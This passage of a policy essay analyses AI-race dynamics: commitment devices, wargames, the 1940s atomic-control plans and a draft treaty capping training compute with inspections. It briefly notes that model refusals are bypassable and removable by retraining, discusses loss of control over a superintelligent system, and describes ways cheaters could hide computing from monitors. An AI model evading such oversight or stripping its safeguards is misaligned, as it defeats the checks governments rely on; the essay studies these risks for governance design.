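| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | An aggressive state will pay too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | An aggressive state will pay too |
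| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its word | Assets held by a third party | The stake may be too small, or the state may seize it back |

Mobilizing troops and maintaining a base are standard ways for a state to show that it is willing to fight. Such spending reveals little about whether the state will show restraint. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, because it wants to survive until it can dominate. It will therefore spend as much as the peaceful state would to make a promise of restraint believable, and break that promise later.

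Tying hands could work if the penalty for breaking a promise were large enough. In Patell and Guest's formal model, the penalty must be at least as great as the value of dominance. Even an aggressive state would then keep its promise, so its rival would not need to know its true intentions. In the example, A has to promise B 130 of its future wealth, so A could gain up to 130 by breaking the promise. Everything A has today is worth only 100, so a deposit made from it would be too small unless the deposit grew along with A's economy.

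Patell and Guest consider placing such a deposit in escrow, where a third party holds it and returns it only if the United States keeps its word. But if the money came back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break its promise. They suggest keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely as long as the United States kept its promise, and the host could destroy them if it didn't. A state with a decisive advantage might seize the chips, although it would have to attack the host and its rival at the same time.

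A foreclosure guarantee makes trampling impossible instead of penalizing it. The United States could build models that lack dangerous abilities, such as inventing new weapons, or models that refuse to use them even on official orders. Both are difficult. Refusals are unreliable, as the bypass of Fable's safeguards showed, and anyone with the weights can easily train them away. A model that never helps to design a weapon might still make a discovery that engineers use to build one, or help to build a successor without the restriction.

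A rival would have to check the models it knows about and find out whether there are any others. To prove that no secret models exist, the United States might have to account for most of its large computers. Governments would face the same task under a treaty.

Two further proposals concern weapons. Active shields would fire only after the other side had attacked, so nobody could use them to start a war. Automatic degradation would disable valuable American assets, such as military data centers, if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a rough precedent, since United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Each side would have a strong reason to fool the sensors, and Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept such a device today.

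Their more practical measures are modest. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including a covert one, and fuller reports on secret weapons programs. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Some of these steps could backfire, because new rules for AI-designed weapons might lead Beijing to think that such weapons are close.

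The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's two limits will do little to reassure a rival state. The Pentagon might object less to limits the government wrote itself, but the government could also remove those limits.

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the whole approach, saying that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence and that American assurances would not reassure Russia. If B were certain that A would soon have a decisive system and that A wanted to use it, they would be right about any measure the United States could realistically take soon. Patell and Guest largely concede this. Restraint is most likely to work when B is unsure and close to its threshold, and it takes little enough effort to be worth trying even if a government also prepares for sabotage.

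### Doubts about a decisive advantage and a preventive attack

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon bases his skepticism about invading a nuclear power on practical difficulties. To disarm an enemy, a state would have to find and destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, using a plan it could never test in real conditions. The enemy could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect them from computer networks, and find other ways to deliver them. A perfect defense against a nuclear attack would face similar problems.

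If he is right, the example understates the cost of war. Suppose fighting costs each side 200 instead of 20. B expects only 0.5 × 500 − 200 = 50 from attacking, so A can keep the peace by giving B half of today's benefit, even if B is sure that the system will be decisive. This assumes that the worst outcome for B if it waits is getting nothing later. If B's leaders expect A to destroy their state, they may value that future at −100. Then even all of today's benefit leaves them with 0, which is less than the 50 they expect from attacking, so they attack.

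Leaders' beliefs therefore matter as much as the technology's actual capabilities. Karl Mueller notes in the same volume that a government that fears a disarming strike could attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is a fantasy. Governments may also misjudge their chances because they cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that an undetected cyberattack could leave a state confident in forces that its enemy had already compromised.

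Mazarr doubts that power will shift suddenly. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and to take years to produce better weapons. The narrow gap between the United States and China supports his view. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. But Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country that automated AI research first could pull far ahead of a rival only months behind. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining also makes Mazarr's slow timetable far from certain.

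Powell's condition depends on how quickly the odds in a war change, not on how quickly models improve. A state whose AI system designs a new drone in an afternoon still has to manufacture the drones in large numbers, test them and train people to use them. This work would spread the shift in the odds over several years, giving the two states more chances to adjust their bargain. Cyberweapons are the main exception, because a state can use them almost as soon as it has written the software.

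In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about speed. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage replies that speed itself is dangerous because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Powell's example of the 1930s counts against relying on openness alone, because showing B the truth lowers the risk of war only if A's system is less threatening than B had feared.

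China does not appear to expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, likewise find that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They worry that the United States could provoke such a race, and quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Whatever Trump means by it, the slogan is close to the belief that leads B to attack in Powell's model.

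Rendall and colleagues also stress that the winner might lose control of its system. If so, winning is worth less to A than it seems, and A has its own reason to slow down. But B would have reason to fear the project even if it fully trusted A's intentions, so A's promises of restraint would reassure B less.

Several RAND researchers conclude that the United States should prepare to withstand shocks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that it make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr would add a mutual promise not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind.

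The two camps give opposite advice on protecting data centers. Mazarr would disperse and harden them so that nobody is tempted to attack them, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see this as a drastic escalation. The better advice depends on how much B fears the finished system. If B is only mildly worried, hardening will probably deter it from interfering with the project. If B believes its survival is at stake, hardening rules out the milder forms of sabotage, so B must choose between submission and war.

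### How players behave in tabletop exercises

No government has yet faced this decision, so researchers have studied it with tabletop exercises. Players take the roles of officials or executives and respond to an invented crisis, while organizers describe the consequences.

One such game, *Intelligence Rising*, was played in 43 sessions over four years. Players usually form four teams representing governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Google or Baidu. The teams compete for researchers, computing power and data as AI advances.

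Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) summarizes the developers' findings that companies generally began to race and often told governments they cared about safety while giving it low priority internally. The developers also found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. They said this concern had grown over the years.

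They also found that interrupting the supply of chips slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. This matters for MAIM because Hendrycks and Khoja count disrupting the fragile chip supply among a saboteur's best tools. If players' behavior is any guide, doing so might delay a rival somewhat and bring a larger conflict closer.

The game is better evidence that people *can* reason their way to a preventive attack than that real governments would. Its rules put the teams in something like a race, and one of its stated aims is to make players aware of catastrophic risks. The findings rest on what the organizers remember and judge important, and "sometimes" could mean two sessions or twenty. Players also know that nobody will die if they order a strike, so ordering one is probably easier for them than it would be for a president.

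RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate deliberations within one government. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis, and an organizer plays the national security adviser. According to *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), each scenario combines an immediate threat to the United States with a sign of where AI is heading. The players work out what the event means, discuss options supposedly prepared by their staff, and recommend a response to the president. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran one scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times.

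Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players per session. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its page on the games.

Such exercises can show officials that they lack a plan, or that two departments each expect the other to act. They are much less useful for judging whether a rival would attack. Everyone on the committee plays an American, so the organizers decide what Beijing does, and the prepared options steer players toward choices RAND had already thought of. Players also have little time in two hours to negotiate with an opponent, break a promise and deal with the consequences.

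A game could test Powell's argument more directly. One team would play the rising state and another its rival, each with private information about the new system. In half the sessions the organizers would enforce any deal the teams made, and in the other half either team could break it. If rivals attacked about as often in both halves, the inability to make binding promises would probably not be the main reason for the attacks. The organizers would need dozens of sessions to tell, and players with experience of real negotiations.

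## Plans of 1943 and 1946 to share control of atomic energy

Governments in the 1940s held real negotiations over a decisive weapon, which players in an exercise can only imitate. In August 1943 the United States and Britain agreed on how they would share an atomic bomb that did not yet exist. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States offered to put its atomic plants under an international body and eventually give up its bombs. The 1943 agreement was breaking down within a year of the end of the war, and the 1946 plan never took effect.

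### The Quebec Agreement

Britain was the first country to start an organized atomic bomb program. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Britain could not spare the resources in wartime, so it paused the work and moved its experts into the American Manhattan Project, which it joined as a junior partner. President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill set out the terms in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which used the code name "Tube Alloys" for the project. The two governments promised never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about it without each other's consent.

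The second promise gave Britain a veto over the use of a weapon that the United States was mostly paying for. It was also easy to apply, because there could be no doubt about whether a bomb had been dropped. Britain formally consented to the bombing of Japan in July 1945.

The terms on sharing knowledge were looser. British and American scientists working on the same problems would exchange information fully, but the partners would share information about the design and operation of large plants through "ad hoc arrangements" as the work required. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant. Churchill also gave up any claim to postwar industrial and commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair, which left the president with the residual control rights for peacetime.

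In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill added a written promise that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died the following April, and Churchill lost an election in July. American officials had no authenticated copy of the promise and had to ask the British for a photocopy. Zaidi and Dafoe write that most policymakers, including the new president, Harry Truman, had not known of the wartime agreement to cooperate, and that Truman ignored it once he found out.

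Truman and Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, signed a new memorandum in November 1945 that called for "full and effective cooperation". Britain soon decided to build reactors to make its own plutonium, a bomb material, and wanted American designs. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to help. Truman answered that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. This reading suited the United States, but it had some support in the Quebec text, which had also treated research and plants differently.

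The partners could not easily write a clearer agreement either. The United Nations (UN) Charter required members to register new treaties for publication, and American officials feared that a published treaty on atomic cooperation would upset the UN's talks on international control. So they used the hope of an international agreement as a reason not to carry out the one they already had with their partners.

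Congress settled the matter with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The act restricted the sharing of atomic information with every foreign country, including Britain. Probably few of the legislators who voted for it knew what Roosevelt had promised Britain.

Britain still had uranium. In July 1946 the two countries had agreed to split newly available ore equally, so Britain's share piled up while the American program ran short. In January 1948 they replaced the Quebec Agreement with a looser understanding. After that, the United States got most of the ore, and Britain got information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed. Britain also lost its veto over the use of the bomb. It tested its own bomb in October 1952.

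After the war, Britain benefited more from its stock of ore than from the signed promises. The Quebec Agreement was made early enough, but it bound only the few people who knew about it, and most of them had left office by the time it mattered. Roosevelt could hardly have asked Congress to approve it in 1943 without revealing the project to Germany. The terms were also meant to get the bomb finished as fast as possible, and included little about what each partner could demand afterwards.

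### A proposal for an international owner

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted an early agreement with the Soviet Union as well. In 1944 he urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the project and start negotiating before the bomb was ready. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that he mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. The two governments waited, so nobody knows whether the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, would have accepted limits before either side had a weapon.

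In January 1946 the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission to develop international controls. The State Department formed a committee under its second-ranking official, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. Five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, did most of the work. One of them was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the consultants' study, became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

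The consultants first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. Much of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge the owner's intentions. One plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists and even students. Good scientists would not want such a dreary job, and without them the inspectors could not recognize a factory built on an unfamiliar principle. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

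Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled uranium controlled atomic energy. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium mines and run every "dangerous" activity, meaning mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives. States and companies could do other work under licence, such as making medical tracers and running small research reactors.

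Letting only the Authority mine uranium would make the inspectors' job much simpler, because any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority would also do its own research, which would attract better staff and keep it as well informed as anyone who tried to evade it.

The consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, its rivals could seize theirs and nobody would gain much of a lead. They did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against the host country. Spreading out the plants and stockpiles was also meant to protect members if the UN itself collapsed.

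Part of the plan relied on suppliers "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in material that the consultants thought would make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a skilled state could reverse the process with a large effort, and estimated that turning a power reactor's fuel into a few weapons would take two or three years. Other scientists attacked the idea as soon as the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing never worked as hoped.

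### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. He kept the Authority but gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining. His main addition was punishment for violations. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US Department of Energy history.

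In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto sanctions. Baruch wanted no veto over punishment for atomic violations.

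Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons. States would have to destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and pass laws to punish violations within six months, according to a press report from the time, the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Soviet proposal |
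|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | International authority | National governments |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Left to negotiation | After the controls are working | Within three months |
| Who punishes violators | Not specified | Penalties fixed in the treaty, with no veto | National courts and the Security Council, with the veto |

Baruch put most of his effort into opposing the veto, which was probably a mistake. The journalist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, a Security Council veto would not stop the other members from responding however they liked, including by going to war. Ending the veto would therefore have gained the United States little, but the Soviet Union relied on it as its main protection in an organization where the United States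 and its friends had most of the votes. Baruch had also told the American public that the point was essential, which made it hard for him to drop.

### Who would give up what first

Any plan had to be carried out in steps, and any order of steps would favor somebody. Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were fully working. Long before that, the Authority would survey the world's uranium, including deposits inside the Soviet Union. Acheson's committee had estimated that the information the United States would need to disclose at the start could shorten another country's five-year bomb program by a year at most.

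The Soviet Union would have given up more at the beginning. Wallace told Truman that it had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He said the United States was asking it to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have stopped after the survey, kept its bombs, and known where Soviet resources were.

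Bomber crews could have used that map. American generals, including Curtis LeMay, argued in these years for striking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to destroy the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan.

Gromyko's proposed sequence had the opposite problem. The United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building, while the much larger Soviet army stayed in Europe. This is the commitment problem again, because whichever side moved first would have had to trust the other to do its part.

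Small matching steps might have helped, such as a survey of one Soviet region in return for the transfer of one American plant. But the United States had only a handful of important sites and, in January 1946, about seven bombs, so each American step would have been large. If the deal had collapsed, the Soviet Union also could not have taken back what a survey had revealed about the location of its mines, whereas the United States could have built new bombs.

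### The vote of December 1946

The Soviet position softened slightly in the autumn. In July Gromyko had told a committee of the Commission that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated (*Atomic Energy Control*, Papers Past). In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose all verification. Stalin agreed in November to propose permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, as cables from his archive show (David Holloway, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Wilson Center).

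Baruch pressed for a decision anyway. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that on 30 December the Commission adopted a report containing his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was not binding, and the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council sent the question back to the Commission in March 1947. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, follows the talks to May 1948, when the negotiators admitted they were deadlocked, and to their suspension in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August.

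### Why the plan failed

The simplest explanation for the failure of the 1946 talks is that neither government sincerely wanted an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Holloway thinks the cables show careful attention to the Soviet Union's public position, but not that Stalin considered an agreement possible or desirable. Baruch's team preferred no deal to one that required real concessions, and Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946. Each government also hoped to blame the other if the talks failed.

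Gromyko gave this view some support forty years later, when he said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. But he added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If that was Stalin's reason, his insincerity came partly from mistrust, and a more believable American offer might have changed his mind. But Stalin could have wanted the bomb whatever Truman did. Historians cannot settle this from the archives, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution that much less is known about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

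Inspection would have been a serious obstacle even if both governments had been sincere. The United States needed enough access to be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret program, and Stalin had good reason to think that so much access would endanger his country. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied both. Inspection and the problem of who would go first contributed more to the failure than Baruch's words and actions did.

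News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 reduced American public support for international control, but historians disagree about how much it affected policy. American secrecy also did harm. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, usually told officials that the Soviet Union would need about 20 years to build a bomb. He was counting on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium to delay the Soviets, so few people could check his reasoning. Two government scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up in about four years, and they were nearly right. Officials who believed Groves thought they would lose little by letting the talks fail.

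For domestic political reasons, the United States chose a negotiator who knew little about atomic energy, and American scientists spent much of 1946 lobbying over the domestic Atomic Energy Act instead of examining the international plan. Wu also faults American officials for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviets needed. Even without these failings, the United States would have had to ask Stalin to open his country to foreigners. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking alone would probably not have produced an agreement.

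The failure did not lead to the preventive war that Powell's model might predict, though the United States was about to lose its monopoly. Groves's error helped prevent one, because a government that expects to stay ahead for 20 years has little reason to attack. The United States also had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, did not know where many of the Soviet plants were, and had a public that was tired of war. A uranium survey would have revealed some of the missing targets, so Soviet secrecy may have made an American attack less likely.

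Zaidi and Dafoe think equal strength might have made a bargain easier to reach, because the two sides could then have given up similar things at the same time. The first agreements to limit American and Soviet nuclear arsenals came in 1972, when both countries had thousands of weapons. If that is the right lesson, an agreement is hardest to reach when one side already has the weapon and the other is still working on it. An agreement may be easier to reach before anyone has the weapon, but rivals didn't try that in the 1940s. Roosevelt and Churchill were allies, and they never made Bohr's offer to Stalin.

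### How far the comparison with AI holds

Many writers on AI look to this history, and some proposals for an international AI body borrow directly from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The best argument for the comparison is that inspectors enforcing an AI treaty could count the chips and large data centers that AI depends on, much as the Authority was meant to keep track of uranium.

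But chips are harder to control than uranium. In 1946 almost nobody had an innocent use for a large quantity of uranium, so an unauthorized mine would have been a clear warning. Companies use big data centers for many harmless purposes, so an inspector would have to find out what each one was computing. The consultants thought that kind of inspection was hopeless. A treaty could require a licence for every data center above a certain size, so that an unlicensed one would be a clear warning, but better training methods would keep lowering the dangerous size. The consultants expected the boundary between safe and dangerous nuclear work to move too, and wanted the Authority to review it constantly.

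Finished models are even harder to contain, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole system, whereas a few grams of stolen plutonium are not enough to make a bomb. Spreading data centers among rival countries might still preserve a balance between them, since each host could seize a full copy, but it would also give thieves more places to steal one. Safeguards trained into a model resemble denatured fuel, but they are much easier to remove.

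Governments owned the atomic projects of the 1940s and could have given them up by treaty. Private companies build most frontier AI, and *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that international organizations are poorly suited to including such companies and often oppose doing so. This difference may shrink, since the American export order of June 2026 showed that a government can control access to a company's models. The two technologies also differ in civilian value, and that difference will probably last. Atomic power stations had not yet been built in 1946, so handing them to an international body would have closed no existing business. An AI treaty would limit products that people already pay for and work with.

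The bomb's danger was also obvious after Hiroshima, whereas the accidents people fear from AI can seem theoretical until one happens. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back, it gains little from building more, which later made it easier to agree on limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point of diminishing returns for AI. If they are right, two states that agreed to stop at equal strength would each still have a strong reason to go a little further.

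## A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence and the diplomacy of 2026

If two rival states are to stop at equal strength, each needs a way to check that the other has stopped. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted such an agreement article by article. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The paper acknowledges that the political will is missing, and no government has adopted the draft. But it specifies who would decide what in far more detail than anything governments agreed in 2026.

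The treaty's drafters fear a superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the two countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want nearly every country to join, and the treaty would let members stop those that stay out.

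### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could test for that safely, so the working limits are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which inspectors can count. The draft presents limits on what a model can do as preferable, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

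| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, inspection of code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

The draft presumes that any developer who breaks these limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser therefore doesn't have to prove intent, only what the developer did. OpenAI and Microsoft never had such a simple test for AGI.

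The ban would have covered leading models even in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published weights, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, because nobody can recall published weights, but they could not improve them much with further training.

The draft measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. Companies would still own their chips but would have to keep any group more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the ban by accident.

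Each member would have 120 days to register these groups of chips, giving their location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers. Members would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. This is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

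At each site, inspectors would have to distinguish running an old model from training a new one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables would hinder training while still allowing old models to run. Inspectors could also measure electricity use, install tamper-proof cameras and rerun declared work to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Intelligence agencies and armed forces could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors.

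Members would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, lets developers spread training across hidden sites, or improves AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial. Officials could plausibly keep track of that many people, but the paper estimates that millions more know the basics.

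### The Executive Council and its sources of information

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and act only by consensus. It would appoint a director-general to run the Coalition Technical Body, which would keep the chip register and coordinate inspections. Either Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. The director-general could lower a training threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

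The technical body would rely for intelligence on members' "national technical means" (an arms control term for satellites, intercepted signals and the like) rather than on spies of its own. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's surveillance or hide from it. The technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, so that each could reach its own judgment.

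Employees who reported a secret project would get protection from retaliation, and other members would offer them and their families asylum. The treaty would rely heavily on whistleblowers because satellites cannot show what a small research team is doing inside a military facility.

### A suspected training run

Suppose that country A, an ordinary member, sees from satellite images that a warehouse in country B gives off a lot of heat. A suspects that the warehouse holds 1,000 undeclared H100s. At the speed the paper assumes, these chips could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days.

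A writes to B and informs the director-general and the Council. B has 36 hours to acknowledge the letter and five days to explain. B answers that a film studio uses the warehouse for animation. If A doesn't believe this, it can ask the Council to adjudicate and to order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. A could also have requested the inspection at once, because the draft allows any member to do so on credible information.

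The Council may ask for documents, hold closed technical sessions or order the inspection. If the United States and China both agree to the inspection, B must open the warehouse within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both A and B must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council raises the limit.

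If A went straight to the Council and it decided the same day, inspectors could be inside within about two days. If A first gave B the full five days, inspectors would need at least a week. Either way, they might arrive after B had finished training. The draft treaty's short deadlines are meant to get members to wait for a ruling before acting alone, but there is no deadline for the ruling itself.

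If inspectors find a banned training run, the Council can impose more monitoring, make B give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage and military strikes. This list does not mention the trained model, but it is not exhaustive, so the Council could also demand that B delete the weights. Inspectors could not rule out that B had kept a copy.

### When the accused country sits on the Council

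Suppose that China suspects the United States. The United States has the same 36 hours and five days to reply, but a challenge inspection requires consensus, so the United States can then refuse one. It could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the agreement or a call for sanctions. A smaller country that accused the United States would face the same obstacle, even with China's support. The draft does not require an accused Council member to abstain, and its article on disputes provides no appeal to a court.

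China would still have its satellites, the technical body's data and its inspectors at declared American training sites. The United States would also have some reason to allow the inspection, since China could refuse the next American request. But an American refusal would be hard to interpret, because the United States might be protecting a military secret unrelated to AI.

If China remained convinced, the draft would let it act alone. Any member with "credible evidence" of a banned project may sabotage it through a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb them. The member should normally try sanctions or the UN Security Council first, but may skip them in an emergency. China would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or overthrow the government. The United States would have promised in advance not to retaliate. Afterwards the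 Council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, and China could presumably block any criticism.

Under these rules, a country needs American consent to inspect an American data center but can attack one without anyone's consent. This is a serious flaw, because an inspection is much less dangerous than an attack and might show that no attack is needed. It also repeats a mistake from the debate over the Baruch Plan, whose critics pointed out that a veto cannot stop a country from going to war. Few governments would keep a promise not to retaliate if a rival bombed their territory.

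The authors reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. They put the threat in writing because a clear threat deters better and because the text can then limit how states carry it out. This reasonably defends including the article on attacks, but it does not explain why inspections should be harder to authorize.

Older treaties suggest better rules. The draft treaty models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A two-member Council could not use that rule in a dispute between its own members. It could copy the 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which at first let each side make 20 short-notice inspections a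 year without the other's permission, though only at listed sites. States may still not use a right to inspect. No member of the chemical convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years.

### Objections to the draft

**Hidden computing** is the most obvious way to cheat. The authors think intelligence agencies can probably find a data center with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. They propose combining sales records, power use, interviews with data center technicians and tips from whistleblowers. They admit a government could undermine the search for chips on its own territory.

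The danger depends on how much training a hidden site could do. A site with a thousand H100s could break the ban in 12 days, but it would need more than three years for a run a hundred times larger. To finish the larger run sooner, a cheat would need either far more chips, which would be easier to spot, or much better training methods.

**More efficient algorithms** could make those better methods available. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with about 1.2 × 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s could do that in nine days instead of two years. Some advances also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought roughly two years' worth of progress at once.

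This is why the draft treaty would restrict research, although its authors say they dislike doing so. Without such restrictions, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. But research is easier to hide than a data center, and the authors acknowledge that a few people with common equipment might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed.

Part of the draft may already be out of date. It rests on an August 2025 judgment that running existing models could not do much to bring about superintelligence, so inspectors needed to watch only for training. The draft warned that this would change once AI could automate much of AI research, which has begun to happen at Anthropic and OpenAI. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to let inspectors see what models are working on, which would expose far more commercial and military secrets than counting chips.

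**The loss of benefits** would be large. People could keep today's models, and the technical body could approve bigger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. But the world would go without more capable general models for years or decades. The paper also predicts costs to industry and financial markets, and the United States would give up its lead. The restriction on chip-making research could also slow progress in ordinary electronics, because factories use some of the same processes to make phone chips and AI chips.

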